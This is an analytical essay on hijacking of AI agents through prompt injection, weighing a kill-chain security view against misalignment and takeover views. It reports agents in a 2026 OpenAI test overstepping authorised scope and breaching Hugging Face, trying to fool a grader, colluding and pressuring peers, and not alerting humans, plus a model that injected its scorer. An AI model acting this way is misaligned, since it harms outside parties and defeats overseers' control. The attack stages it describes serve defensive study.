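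Hackers normally carry out reconnaissance before they break in, but in a promptware attack the model does it afterwards. The injected text gets the model to list the files, tools and other agents within reach and work out what harm they allow, so the attacker does not need to know in advance what sort of agent will open the page. This stage of the kill chain comes closest to the fifth premise, because the model's own reasoning serves the attacker. Only one of the 36 incidents includes this kind of reconnaissance, and in that case the attacker typed the prompt in directly. In many attacks, the attacker plans the later steps in advance for one particular application.

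Persistence, the fourth stage, appears in 17 incidents. Ordinary malware persists by saving itself on a computer and setting itself to run again. An injection can persist as plain text, either in an email or calendar entry that the agent may retrieve later, or in the agent's long-term memory, which enters every new conversation. In the second case, closing the session does not free the agent from the attacker's instructions.

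The fifth stage, command and control, lets the attacker send new orders. A conventional implant gets these orders by contacting a server, while a hijacked agent fetches them as text from the web. In two incidents, attackers did this through prompts alone. In one, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly check posts on the code-sharing site GitHub for commands. In the other, Microsoft's Copilot kept requesting new prompts from the attacker's server during a session. Several other attackers got an agent to run code and then installed ordinary remote-control software, after which they no longer needed the model.

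Lateral movement is the spread of an attack to other programs, users or devices. Ordinary malware spreads through network flaws and stolen passwords, while promptware spreads through the documents, messages and permissions that agents share. Lateral movement appears in 11 incidents, but the category is broad. In four, the agent abused its permissions to reach something else, and a few involved self-replicating prompts.

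The last stage is the harm itself, such as theft, fraud, control of household devices or running the attacker's code. Unlike malware, which brings its own harmful program, promptware relies on what the agent can already do, so Brodt and colleagues write that the severity is "bounded by the capabilities of the compromised application". That limit is less reassuring for an agent that can run commands than for a chatbot, because the code the agent runs can begin a conventional attack on everything else the computer can reach. The first real financial loss they record came in November 2024, when someone posing as an administrator got $47,000 out of Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet.

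*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the website Lawfare, describes an attack with five stages. The attacker hid instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, it read the title, and the instructions later led it to open Zoom and stream video of the victim. The invitation stayed in the calendar, which gave the attack persistence, and the jump to Zoom counted as lateral movement. The attack did not involve reconnaissance or command and control.

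No incident in the paper had more than five stages. Three had two, 11 had three, 13 had four and nine had five. The share with four or more rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. This is a clear trend, but the researchers selected prominent cases. Nearly every attack also has at least three stages, because getting in, overriding instructions and doing some harm each count as one, so a four-stage attack adds only one stage to the basic pattern.

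A catastrophe would probably require an attack that spreads while its author keeps control of it. Eleven of the incidents involved lateral movement and two involved command and control through prompts, but none involved both. This offers little reassurance, because the paper also finds that defenders have concentrated on the first two stages. It lists three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

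### Attacks on groups of agents

An attacker might not have to control each agent separately if the agents react to one another. Franklin and colleagues sort hostile content into six categories by what it targets. Five cover attacks on a single agent or the human supervising it. The sixth, systemic traps, exploits the combined behaviour of many agents, and the researchers think this is easier because current models are similar.

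| Systemic trap | What the attacker does | Evidence cited | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Sends a signal that makes many agents rush for the same scarce thing | Game theory, and simulated learners that overcrowd the best option | Doing this on purpose to deployed language model agents |
| Interdependence cascade | Plants false information that agents amplify by reacting to each other | The 2010 "Flash Crash" among trading algorithms; research on a jailbreak that passes between agents | A planted report setting off a crash among language model agents |
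| Tacit collusion | Plants a signal that competing agents can coordinate on | Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating | An outsider steering such agents |
| Compositional fragments | Splits a harmful prompt into innocent-looking pieces | Hidden triggers in language models that work only when several keys appear together | Several agents putting the pieces back together |
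| Sybil attack | Runs many fake agents to sway a group | Fake drivers that misled navigation apps; simulated agents that pushed a group to a wrong answer | Swaying institutions that rely on agents |

Much of this evidence comes from older or simpler systems. The Flash Crash shows that automated traders can make a market fall faster than people can respond, but it began with one large sell order and didn't involve deceiving a language model. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling systemic traps "a more theoretical attack surface" that they expect to emerge as more agents come into use. But The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept. The two statements are compatible only if a proof of concept for part of an attack counts as one for the whole.

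Hammond and colleagues take up similar dangers in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In the section on security, they treat an agent as a vulnerable extension of the person it represents, which an attacker can use to extract that person's secrets or act against their wishes. They also expect swarms of agents to divide attacks into small pieces, and they warn that localised attacks could have "catastrophic macroscopic outcomes". They cite a 2002 work on networks for this warning, which predates language model agents, and they describe the evidence for worm-like attacks among such agents as preliminary.

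Jones and colleagues (2024) split tasks between two models, giving the harder, harmless-looking parts to a capable model with strict safeguards and the objectionable parts to a weaker model without them. When the task was to produce vulnerable code, Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama 2 each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but 43% of the time together. This is strong evidence that testing models one by one can miss a danger, but it is not evidence about hijacking, because the person running both models intended the harm.

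The report also argues that alignment is not enough, because capable agents that each serve their own principal faithfully can still produce disastrous results together. This supports the conclusion of the five premises for a different reason. The harm comes from agents failing to cooperate, which could happen even if no stranger ever wrote to them.

### Catastrophe without agency

This argument rests on a wider claim, catastrophe without agency, that disaster doesn't require a power-seeking AI. Carlsmith looks for capability, planning and an understanding of power in one system, but no single system needs to have all three. An AI with no plans of its own could be very good at breaking into computers or persuading people, while a government or criminal group supplied the plans. Catastrophe might then become possible years before anyone builds an AI that could plan a takeover itself.

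Critics can fairly say that this is the old problem of dangerous technology in the wrong hands. Defenders of the argument answer that AI is unusual because it is useful for so many kinds of harm and so easy to copy. Either way, the argument is mostly about misuse. With hijacking, an attacker may also gain permissions that no criminal could get by asking.

But if people do the planning, the scale is limited because one group can direct only so many systems at once. To exceed that limit, a hijacker would need agents that work out the details for themselves, so the argument would again depend on the fifth premise. Cascades like the Flash Crash avoid this limit because they need no continuing direction, but for the same reason the attacker has little control over where they stop.

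None of these authors claims that hijacked agents could take over. Schneier and colleagues write that tricking an agent into running code can give an attacker total control, but only of the underlying computer system. Franklin and colleagues describe market crashes, traffic jams and corrupted group decisions. Hammond and colleagues describe the most catastrophic outcomes and note that in some multi-agent risks the agents' vulnerabilities matter more than their objectives, but they do not explain how anyone would gain lasting power through hijacked agents.

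*AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* (2025), a security blog post, comes close to the premise that an agent will pursue an injected goal as readily as any other. It argues that AI follows "our goals, an attacker's goals, or its own internal goals all the same", but it doesn't address how far an agent would go to achieve those goals. The nearest thing to a takeover claim is an anonymous comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, though the comment doesn't mention injection. The commenter suspected that people would lose track or control of millions of interacting agents. Another expert, also without mentioning injection, feared that agents would exploit vulnerabilities faster than humans could intervene.

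Hammond and colleagues also ran a small experiment relevant to cases where the attacker is itself an AI. They trained a version of Llama 2 on 120 invented documents that mentioned how prompt injections can manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it attempted a prompt injection in 4% of cases, and it succeeded in getting a score of 1,000 on a scale with a maximum of ten. It never attempted this when told that a human would score them. The model was small and had just been trained on documents mentioning the technique, but nobody had instructed it to manipulate the score.

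## The case that hijacking is a security problem with limited harm

One can accept that strangers can redirect agents and still doubt that this would lead to catastrophe. On this view, prompt injection is a new software weakness that is unusually hard to fix, but a successful attacker can do only what the agent could already do. Societies have long relied on software and people with weaknesses that nobody fully fixed, and they have coped by limiting the damage any one failure could do.

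Suppose a shop lets an agent answer customers' emails and pay refunds. The payment system, which is ordinary software, rejects any refund above $200 and stops after 50 refunds in a day. If a customer's email hijacks the agent, the attacker can take at most $10,000 a day (50 × $200) until somebody notices. Better training might make a loss less likely, but the shop can calculate the maximum daily loss without knowing how capable the model is, how clever the injected text is or how often injections work.

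The argument holds even if a hijacked agent uses its full ability to plan towards its new aim, because the payment system will still reject the 51st refund. If a thousand shops used the same agent and one injection worked on all of them, the attackers could take $10 million a day, which would be a serious crime wave but not a catastrophe. The argument requires that the agent cannot change the refund limit and that somebody set it low enough.

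### Protections outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in general. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They would prevent disaster by keeping capable systems from gaining too much power. Writers who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that this is possible, so they focus on giving powerful systems the right aims.

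Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to rely on the model to prevent harm, because whether an action is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employees might ask a model to collect public information about them and then to write each one a persuasive email. A marketing department might ask for the same things. The criminal combines these steps in code that the model doesn't see, so the model can't refuse to help criminals without also refusing honest users. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, since they can stop a fraudulent email no matter who or what wrote it.

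Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about misuse, but a hijacked agent lacks context in much the same way. One could try to supply it by letting the model see more of the user's personal information. They object that this violates least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires, and creates new opportunities to steal data. The objection is especially strong for hijacking, because the information that would help an agent recognise an odd request is also what a hijacker would want to steal.

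Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controls from older branches of engineering. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a set threshold, and fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor have less faith in requiring a person to approve every action, because the person tends to start approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful rival.

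They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly, citing a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Slow adoption does little to prevent misuse, and in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Hijacking is different, because the victim must already have an agent with permissions worth exploiting. While power companies hold off on giving agents control of the grid, attackers can't gain that control by hijacking an agent.

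### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about injection

*AI as Normal Technology* never mentions prompt injection in its main text, though a note cites a 2023 paper on hiding instructions in images and sounds to support the claim that models trained to refuse misuse are easy to get around. Hijacking doesn't fit neatly into the essay's categories of risk, because misuse involves a user with bad intentions, misalignment comes from a badly specified objective, and accidents have no attacker. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and they explicitly include harm from attacks on deployed systems, so their remedy covers hijacking.

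They had discussed prompt injection directly in a 2024 newsletter post, *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. They thought companies were paying less attention to hacking, which included prompt injection, than to any other safety or security problem facing AI products. They wrote that "catastrophic hacks are possible", at least in theory, such as a worm that spreads between people's AI assistants. At the time they knew of many demonstrations but no such attack in the wild, and they weren't sure whether this was because of low adoption, the companies' clumsy defences or something else.

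Two prominent sceptics of AI takeover do not rule out a catastrophe through hijacking. Their 2025 essay describes how one injection might reach many victims, since attackers can exploit a weakness in one model across all the applications built on it. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and cite this risk to argue against policies that would leave a few companies in control of powerful AI.

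In the 2026 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor return to internet worms, this time as a precedent for coping with a security threat. Worms did billions of dollars in damage, and the response was to pay people for reporting flaws, build better browsers and operating systems, test software automatically and improve patching. Nobody had to restrict access to the internet. They admit the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down leading shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk.

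This precedent is weaker for prompt injection. Most measures that worked against worms find and fix particular flaws, but no patch can yet make a model reliably distinguish a stranger's instructions from its user's. Phishing is a better precedent. It still works on people after decades, so organisations rely on filters and limited access to contain the damage. But people have defences that models lack. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the example of a drive-through worker who, when told to hand over the money, might say he needs to ask his boss. A language model just makes the decision, and current models fall for flattery and false urgency that wouldn't fool a child.

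### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also recommends limits outside the model. In December 2025 David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison the centre had helped to spread. The security company ThreatDown had reported an earlier warning from the centre under the headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*.

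David C argues that a language model lacks the boundary between commands and data that engineers can enforce in a database. Defences against other classic attacks rely on a similar boundary. For example, some Arm processors tag each region of memory with its purpose and enforce the tag. Engineers who expect an equivalent for language models may trust a product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and he warns them against such claims. He advises system owners to treat injection as a risk that will remain after they have done everything they can.

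His advice has four parts, which he relates to a European standard on AI security. Organisations should make sure developers know about the problem, design systems to limit the damage, make injection harder and monitor for attacks. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases. Monitoring is more promising because attackers will probably need several attempts, and a series of failed tool calls may reveal them before they succeed.

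David C wants ordinary software to constrain what the system does, instead of relying only on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. He likes a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An email assistant that has opened a stranger's message could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't forward the user's files. The rule would block the attack whatever the message contained, but it would also stop the assistant from doing many of the things people want it for. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C thinks a language model may be the wrong tool.

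He doesn't predict that the harm will be limited. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks pushed developers towards better defaults. He warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

### How official documents classify hijacking

Official bodies and companies mostly treat hijacking as a security problem. It is largely missing from the lists of severe risks that determine when a developer must add safeguards or delay a release.

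Three public documents are the most relevant. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The US standards institute, NIST, has published work on testing agents for hijacking. The European Union's code of practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frontier safety frameworks, which list the capabilities that would require stronger precautions.

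| Document | Main risks it covers | Where hijacking appears |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks | No category of its own; prompt injection comes up mainly under technical safeguards |
| NIST's work on agent hijacking, 2025 | Running an attacker's code, large-scale data theft and automated phishing | Under security, as a form of indirect prompt injection |
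| EU code of practice, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Not among the four specified risks |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 version | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Not a threshold; Anthropic reports injection tests in the documents it releases with its models |
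| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Not a tracked category; OpenAI also reports injection tests separately |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 version | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Not a threshold; Google DeepMind treats injection in separate security research |

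Where these frameworks cover cyber risk, the concern is that a model could help someone attack other people's computers, whereas in a hijacking the model is the target. The EU code comes closest to covering hijacking through its category of loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A hijacked agent fits that description while the attack lasts, but the causes the code gives, such as deception and power-seeking, come from the model rather than an outsider.

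The companies test for hijacking, but their frameworks leave it out. Under those frameworks, a model that can help build a weapon crosses a threshold that triggers precautions, while vulnerability to injection is not enough by itself, however easily strangers can redirect the model.

An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, places prompt injection under agent security. It divides responsibility among model developers, companies that deploy agents, tool suppliers, operators of outside services and users. This makes sense because each controls some of an agent's permissions, but it also lets each assume that someone else has set limits on what the agent can do.

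### What separating safety from security can miss

Safety usually means preventing a system from harming the world, and security means protecting the system from attackers. A policy report from Educated Guesswork distinguishes them by whether there is an adversary. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces the division through older industries. In nuclear energy, for example, negotiators dealt with accidents and sabotage separately, and the rules for each developed differently. AI research funding has followed the same pattern. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA ran a separate programme on attacks.

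Hijacking is a security failure, because an attacker compromises the agent, and also a safety failure, because the agent then harms its user or somebody else. Qi and colleagues describe this sequence in general terms and conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. They worry that dividing the two will cause accidental omissions. For example, researchers might call for rules on "AI safety" and mean to include attacks, while legislators understand the term more narrowly and omit them.

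Safety and security engineers also estimate risk differently. Safety engineers can often use past data to predict how frequently a fault will occur. Security engineers plan for the worst case, because attackers adapt to defences in a way that accidents don't. Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure that would happen by chance one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls the trigger can cause every time.

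This points to a gap in the argument that adoption will be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. That is a sensible way to catch a system that makes frequent mistakes or takes commands too literally. But an agent could handle a million ordinary emails almost perfectly and still obey the first malicious one, so a good record doesn't show that it can resist an attack. Organisations would also have to test agents against attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor could readily accept this, since they already borrow many of their controls from cybersecurity.

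Qi and colleagues make a related point about jailbreaks, which critics often dismiss because the resulting bomb-making advice is crude. To a security engineer, a safeguard has failed if an attacker can defeat it, even when the result is harmless today, and it's better to learn this before models become more dangerous. The same applies to demonstrations of hijacking in which the attacker gains very little. But safety training that attackers can defeat may still prevent many accidents.

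*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) recommends that organisations test for both kinds of failure and monitor for signs of compromise as well as accidental faults. Brodt and colleagues object that, even within security, the term "prompt injection" suggests "a simple, singular vulnerability" and so hides the later stages of an attack. They may be right, but the refund limit would still apply at every stage.

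### Whether the limit will hold

The main objection to this view is that the limit rises as agents gain permissions. The shop might raise its maximum refund to $2,000 because customers complain about delays, then let the agent order stock. Eventually, to save staff time, it might let the agent manage the payment system's settings. The limit would then offer no protection, because a hijacked agent could change it.

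Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to have AI complete larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation", but they expect the resulting risks to discourage companies from going too far. They think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison quoted approvingly in December 2025, gives a reason to doubt this. Companies increasingly let AI take consequential actions on the basis of untrusted output. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or stop having people check. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is partly blamed on a similar habit. With hijacking, the errors that would make a company more careful may not appear until somebody attacks. Companies would still learn to be careful from frequent small thefts, but a rare and severe attack might come with no warning.

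Defenders of the limited-harm view can reply that operators choose an agent's permissions and don't have to give the refund agent control of the payment system. In August 2026, Willison endorsed Rehberger's rules for coding agents that run unattended. The rules say operators should isolate the agents from the rest of the computer, restrict their network access and keep passwords and cloud credentials away from them. A reader pointed out that the attack behind this advice wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the malicious website. The same precautions apply to both kinds of attack, which is a good reason to put the limits outside the model.

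But the company that chooses the permissions may not be the one that suffers the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this problem when writing about competition between companies. They point to meatpacking, mining and aviation, where firms neglected safety until regulation made them bear the costs, and they think regulation can work for AI too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens replies that technical progress on alignment is also urgent.

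An operator may also be mistaken about what an agent can do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider had hijacked them, so the incident isn't evidence about prompt injection, but it does show that a capable agent can reach systems its operator never meant it to touch. A hijacked agent with the same skills might do so on an attacker's behalf. The worst case would then include any systems the agent could break into, as well as the tools it was given. The title of Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames the people in charge. That fits the reply that permissions are a choice, provided that those people can learn to contain such agents in time.

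If companies learn to set limits the way they learned to prevent SQL injection, they will suffer breaches first. That is tolerable when they can repair the damage, as a shop can after losing $10,000, but much less so when the first serious failure can't be undone. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, though they blame the concentration of power more than the AI. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

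## The case that takeover still needs an AI with aims of its own

People who fear a takeover by misaligned AI have little faith in refund limits and restricted accounts, because they expect a capable enough system to get around them. Many of them could still agree that hijacking is mainly a security problem. They worry about a system that keeps trying to gain power after people try to stop it, and an agent following a stranger's injected instructions seldom has much reason to do that.

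The best-known recent statement of this fear is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so the systems end up with aims that nobody chose, and that a system far more capable than humans would kill everyone while pursuing those aims. In their account, takeover doesn't require an outsider to give the system its aims. People who hold this view write mostly about the aims that training produces, so the case against hijacking as a route to takeover has to be inferred from their position.

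### What an attacker wants and how long it lasts

Suppose a criminal group hijacks the agents that run a hospital chain's computers and demands a ransom. The group wants money, which is useful only while banks and shops still work, and it needs the hospitals to recover well enough to pay. It will therefore inject instructions for a small task, such as locking certain files and displaying a message. Once the hospitals pay or restore the files from backups, the agents have no reason to continue.

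A government or a would-be dictator might want lasting power. But if hijacked agents helped them get it, the result would be people ruling other people, which is not AI takeover in Carlsmith's argument. That leaves attackers who want destruction for its own sake or want AI in charge. Such people exist, but they are few, and most lack the means.

Even they would meet resistance. The hospitals' engineers would revoke passwords, switch off the agents and warn other hospitals, and the developer would train the model against that injection. Lasting control over humanity would require anticipating such moves for years. An attacker can't write responses to all of them into a web page in advance, and an attacker who keeps sending new orders has to do the planning themselves.

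A misaligned model's aim is stored in its parameters, so every copy starts with the aim and nobody has to deliver it. To remove it, the developer has to retrain the model rather than delete a piece of text, and may not be able to tell whether the retraining worked.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence for this view is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face published an account of the breach. A technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examine how the agents behaved. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wrote its report with a colleague from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI's offices. One of them was Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 essay on takeover describes models that learn to deceive their raters.

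OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

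Some of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the exercises the agents later discussed were among those 198. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass, and noticed that a service supplying software to all the agents could also hold messages. Late on 8 July one agent used it to ask for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

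The agents were soon working as an organisation. An agent with the same exercise as the board's founder, but a larger budget, took over the founder's notes and began assigning work. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to this agent.

By then the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. They didn't submit it right away because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed immediately, but they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected.

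Some of them thought Hugging Face might hold information about the grader. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in, hundreds dropped their other projects, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on the company's production systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Early the next day, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

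OpenAI blames a combination of impossible exercises, models that persist for a long time, and messages that led other models away from their goals. It does not list an outside attacker as a cause.

The clearest contrast with hijacking came just before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the same service since May, and by 4 July they were using it so heavily that it failed. OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, which erased every message, and restarted the tests the next day. By the afternoon of 8 July, new agents were exchanging messages again, although no text remained that could have prompted them to. The habit survived the erasure, as an injected aim would not have, because it was in the model, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced it. However, a habit of asking other agents for help is very different from an aim of gaining power.

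### What moved the agents

METR's investigators had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed an interest in the grader. This was the main motive for about 60, while for roughly 30 it was finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR's account is more detailed, but the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading.

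The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised that they were going beyond this. One noted in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server". They usually continued anyway, in one case because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it"). But one agent kept out of the attack because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none that told one.

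### Whether the agents hijacked one another

The messages between the agents complicate the claim that nobody redirected them. Nobody had authorized the agents to direct each other, so a message that made one agent follow another's instructions would count as prompt injection. METR says the agents may have treated each other's requests as instructions. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool and believes this training carried over to channels the agents improvised.

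Some exchanges look very much like hijacking. The coordinators wanted experiments that would probably ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them, so they had recruiters look for agents with little budget left. One agent agreed to crash the software it was meant to work on, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result could save hundreds of others, and it seems to have given in. Like a hijacked agent, it sacrificed its user's task for somebody else's project.

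The attack on Hugging Face fits that description less well. Nearly all of the 100 agents had their own interest in the grader, while only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour and 21 wanted to help their peers. Agents usually found the board while already looking for a way to cheat.

The agents also understood that the messages came from other agents, and often complied anyway. This differs from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied, in which a model mistakes a stranger's words for its user's. Clearer labels on the text would therefore probably not have stopped these agents.

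The first agents went wrong without being prompted by a message, and messages brought more agents into the group and directed its work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, which seems right. But the incident isn't a clean case of misalignment without injection, because some agents did things for the group that they had no reason of their own to do.

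### How commentators read it

Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident*, calls the incident a textbook case of misalignment. He lists mitigating facts, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. He also considers the objection that the AI was only doing what OpenAI told it to, and replies that "that's how misalignment was always going to work". In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, someone asks an AI for as many paperclips as possible and it turns the whole world into paperclips.

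Alexander also draws on *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, to explain where such an aim might come from. Early language models mostly learned to imitate text, and imitating a helpful assistant looked fairly safe. Developers then trained them to complete long tasks in programming and other fields. On this account, that training gives a model a drive to succeed at its current task, to repeat whatever worked before and to gain abilities that help with tasks in general.

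He wrote before METR's findings came out and got some things wrong. He guessed that the unreleased model was GPT-6, which he later retracted, and he assumed that the agents wanted an answer key. His main point still holds after these corrections, and METR's finding that the instructions ruled out other approaches strengthens the case for misalignment.

Other readers disagreed about how alarming the Hugging Face incident was. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a collection of early reactions, quotes the OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll as saying that if this didn't convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he didn't know what would. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, was calmer and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, with some caution. In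 *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander replies to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he takes to be reassured by how little harm the attack did. Alexander compares this to learning that you have cancer and taking comfort because the first symptom is a mild cough.

Redwood Research studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. A post on its blog about human survival described a kind of misalignment it called "score-seeking", the pursuit of a high score by whatever means work. It warned that AI with this motive would go on to launch recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A score-seeking system may not have a secret long-term plan. But if it became capable enough, the surest way to get a high score might be to take control away from the people who set the scores.

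One reader of the post accepted this as a coherent danger but objected that the incident does not establish it. The agents pursued a goal to extremes during one test, which does not show that they have a goal that persists from one setting to another, or a lasting drive for power. The reader also pointed out that score-seeking is inferred from behaviour. A later post on the Redwood Research blog concludes that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because it raises their score, which supports that inference but not the further step to takeover. Alexander himself cites a similar distinction by the commentator Samuel Hammond, between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is evading human control.

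OpenAI adds that its test conditions were unusual. When it repeated the exercises with the standing instructions and surrounding software its customers get, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

### What the incident implies about injected aims

The incident shows that agents can do serious damage without an attacker. It does not show that attackers add little to the danger, and in one respect it weakens that claim. Each agent had a limited budget and a narrow aim, to pass one exercise. But many left notes so that others could continue their work, and hundreds of these short-lived agents sustained a project for days. A small injected task might lead to something similar.

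A defender of the view can answer that the agents persisted because their training rewarded high scores. The agents ignored the wording of their instructions, so those instructions alone can hardly explain their persistence. An agent that reads an injected task on a web page may not treat it as the task that earns the score, and would then pursue it less stubbornly. This is plausible, but the reports don't test it, because nobody injected a task into these agents and observed how far they would go to complete it.

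The incident provides little evidence for either side about planning against people. The agents thought a great deal about how to get past automated checks but rarely about how to deceive humans. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Takeover may require a long contest with people who notice and respond, and these agents barely engaged in one.

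### Whether more capable agents will see through injections

One could also argue that hijacking will fade as agents improve, leaving misalignment as the lasting problem. An agent able to run a company should be able to tell its owner's instructions from text on a stranger's web page. According to the older theory, an agent with lasting goals of its own would also want to keep them unchanged, so Bostrom's superintelligence would resist an attacker's attempt to replace its goals and would be very hard to hijack.

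But an agent that protects its goals from attackers for this reason would also protect them from its developers. Developers are instead trying to build an agent that readily takes on whatever its user asks. Such an agent is safe from strangers only if it correctly identifies its user.

Newer models resist injections better in tests, but greater skill doesn't guarantee resistance, as KataGo's defeats at Go showed. The Hugging Face agents were skilled enough to break into a company's servers, yet they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. They believed it existed because of a published paper that nobody had written to deceive them. An attacker could perhaps exploit the same weakness by planting a misleading document that contains no instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think this kind of attack will remain possible even if models always know who is speaking.

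On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as somebody else, and another worried that an impostor could use any name on the board. Without being asked, agents then devised a sensible defence. They added cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. METR also found an agent that wondered whether to verify a signature and then seems to have acted on the message without doing so.

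### An AI as the attacker

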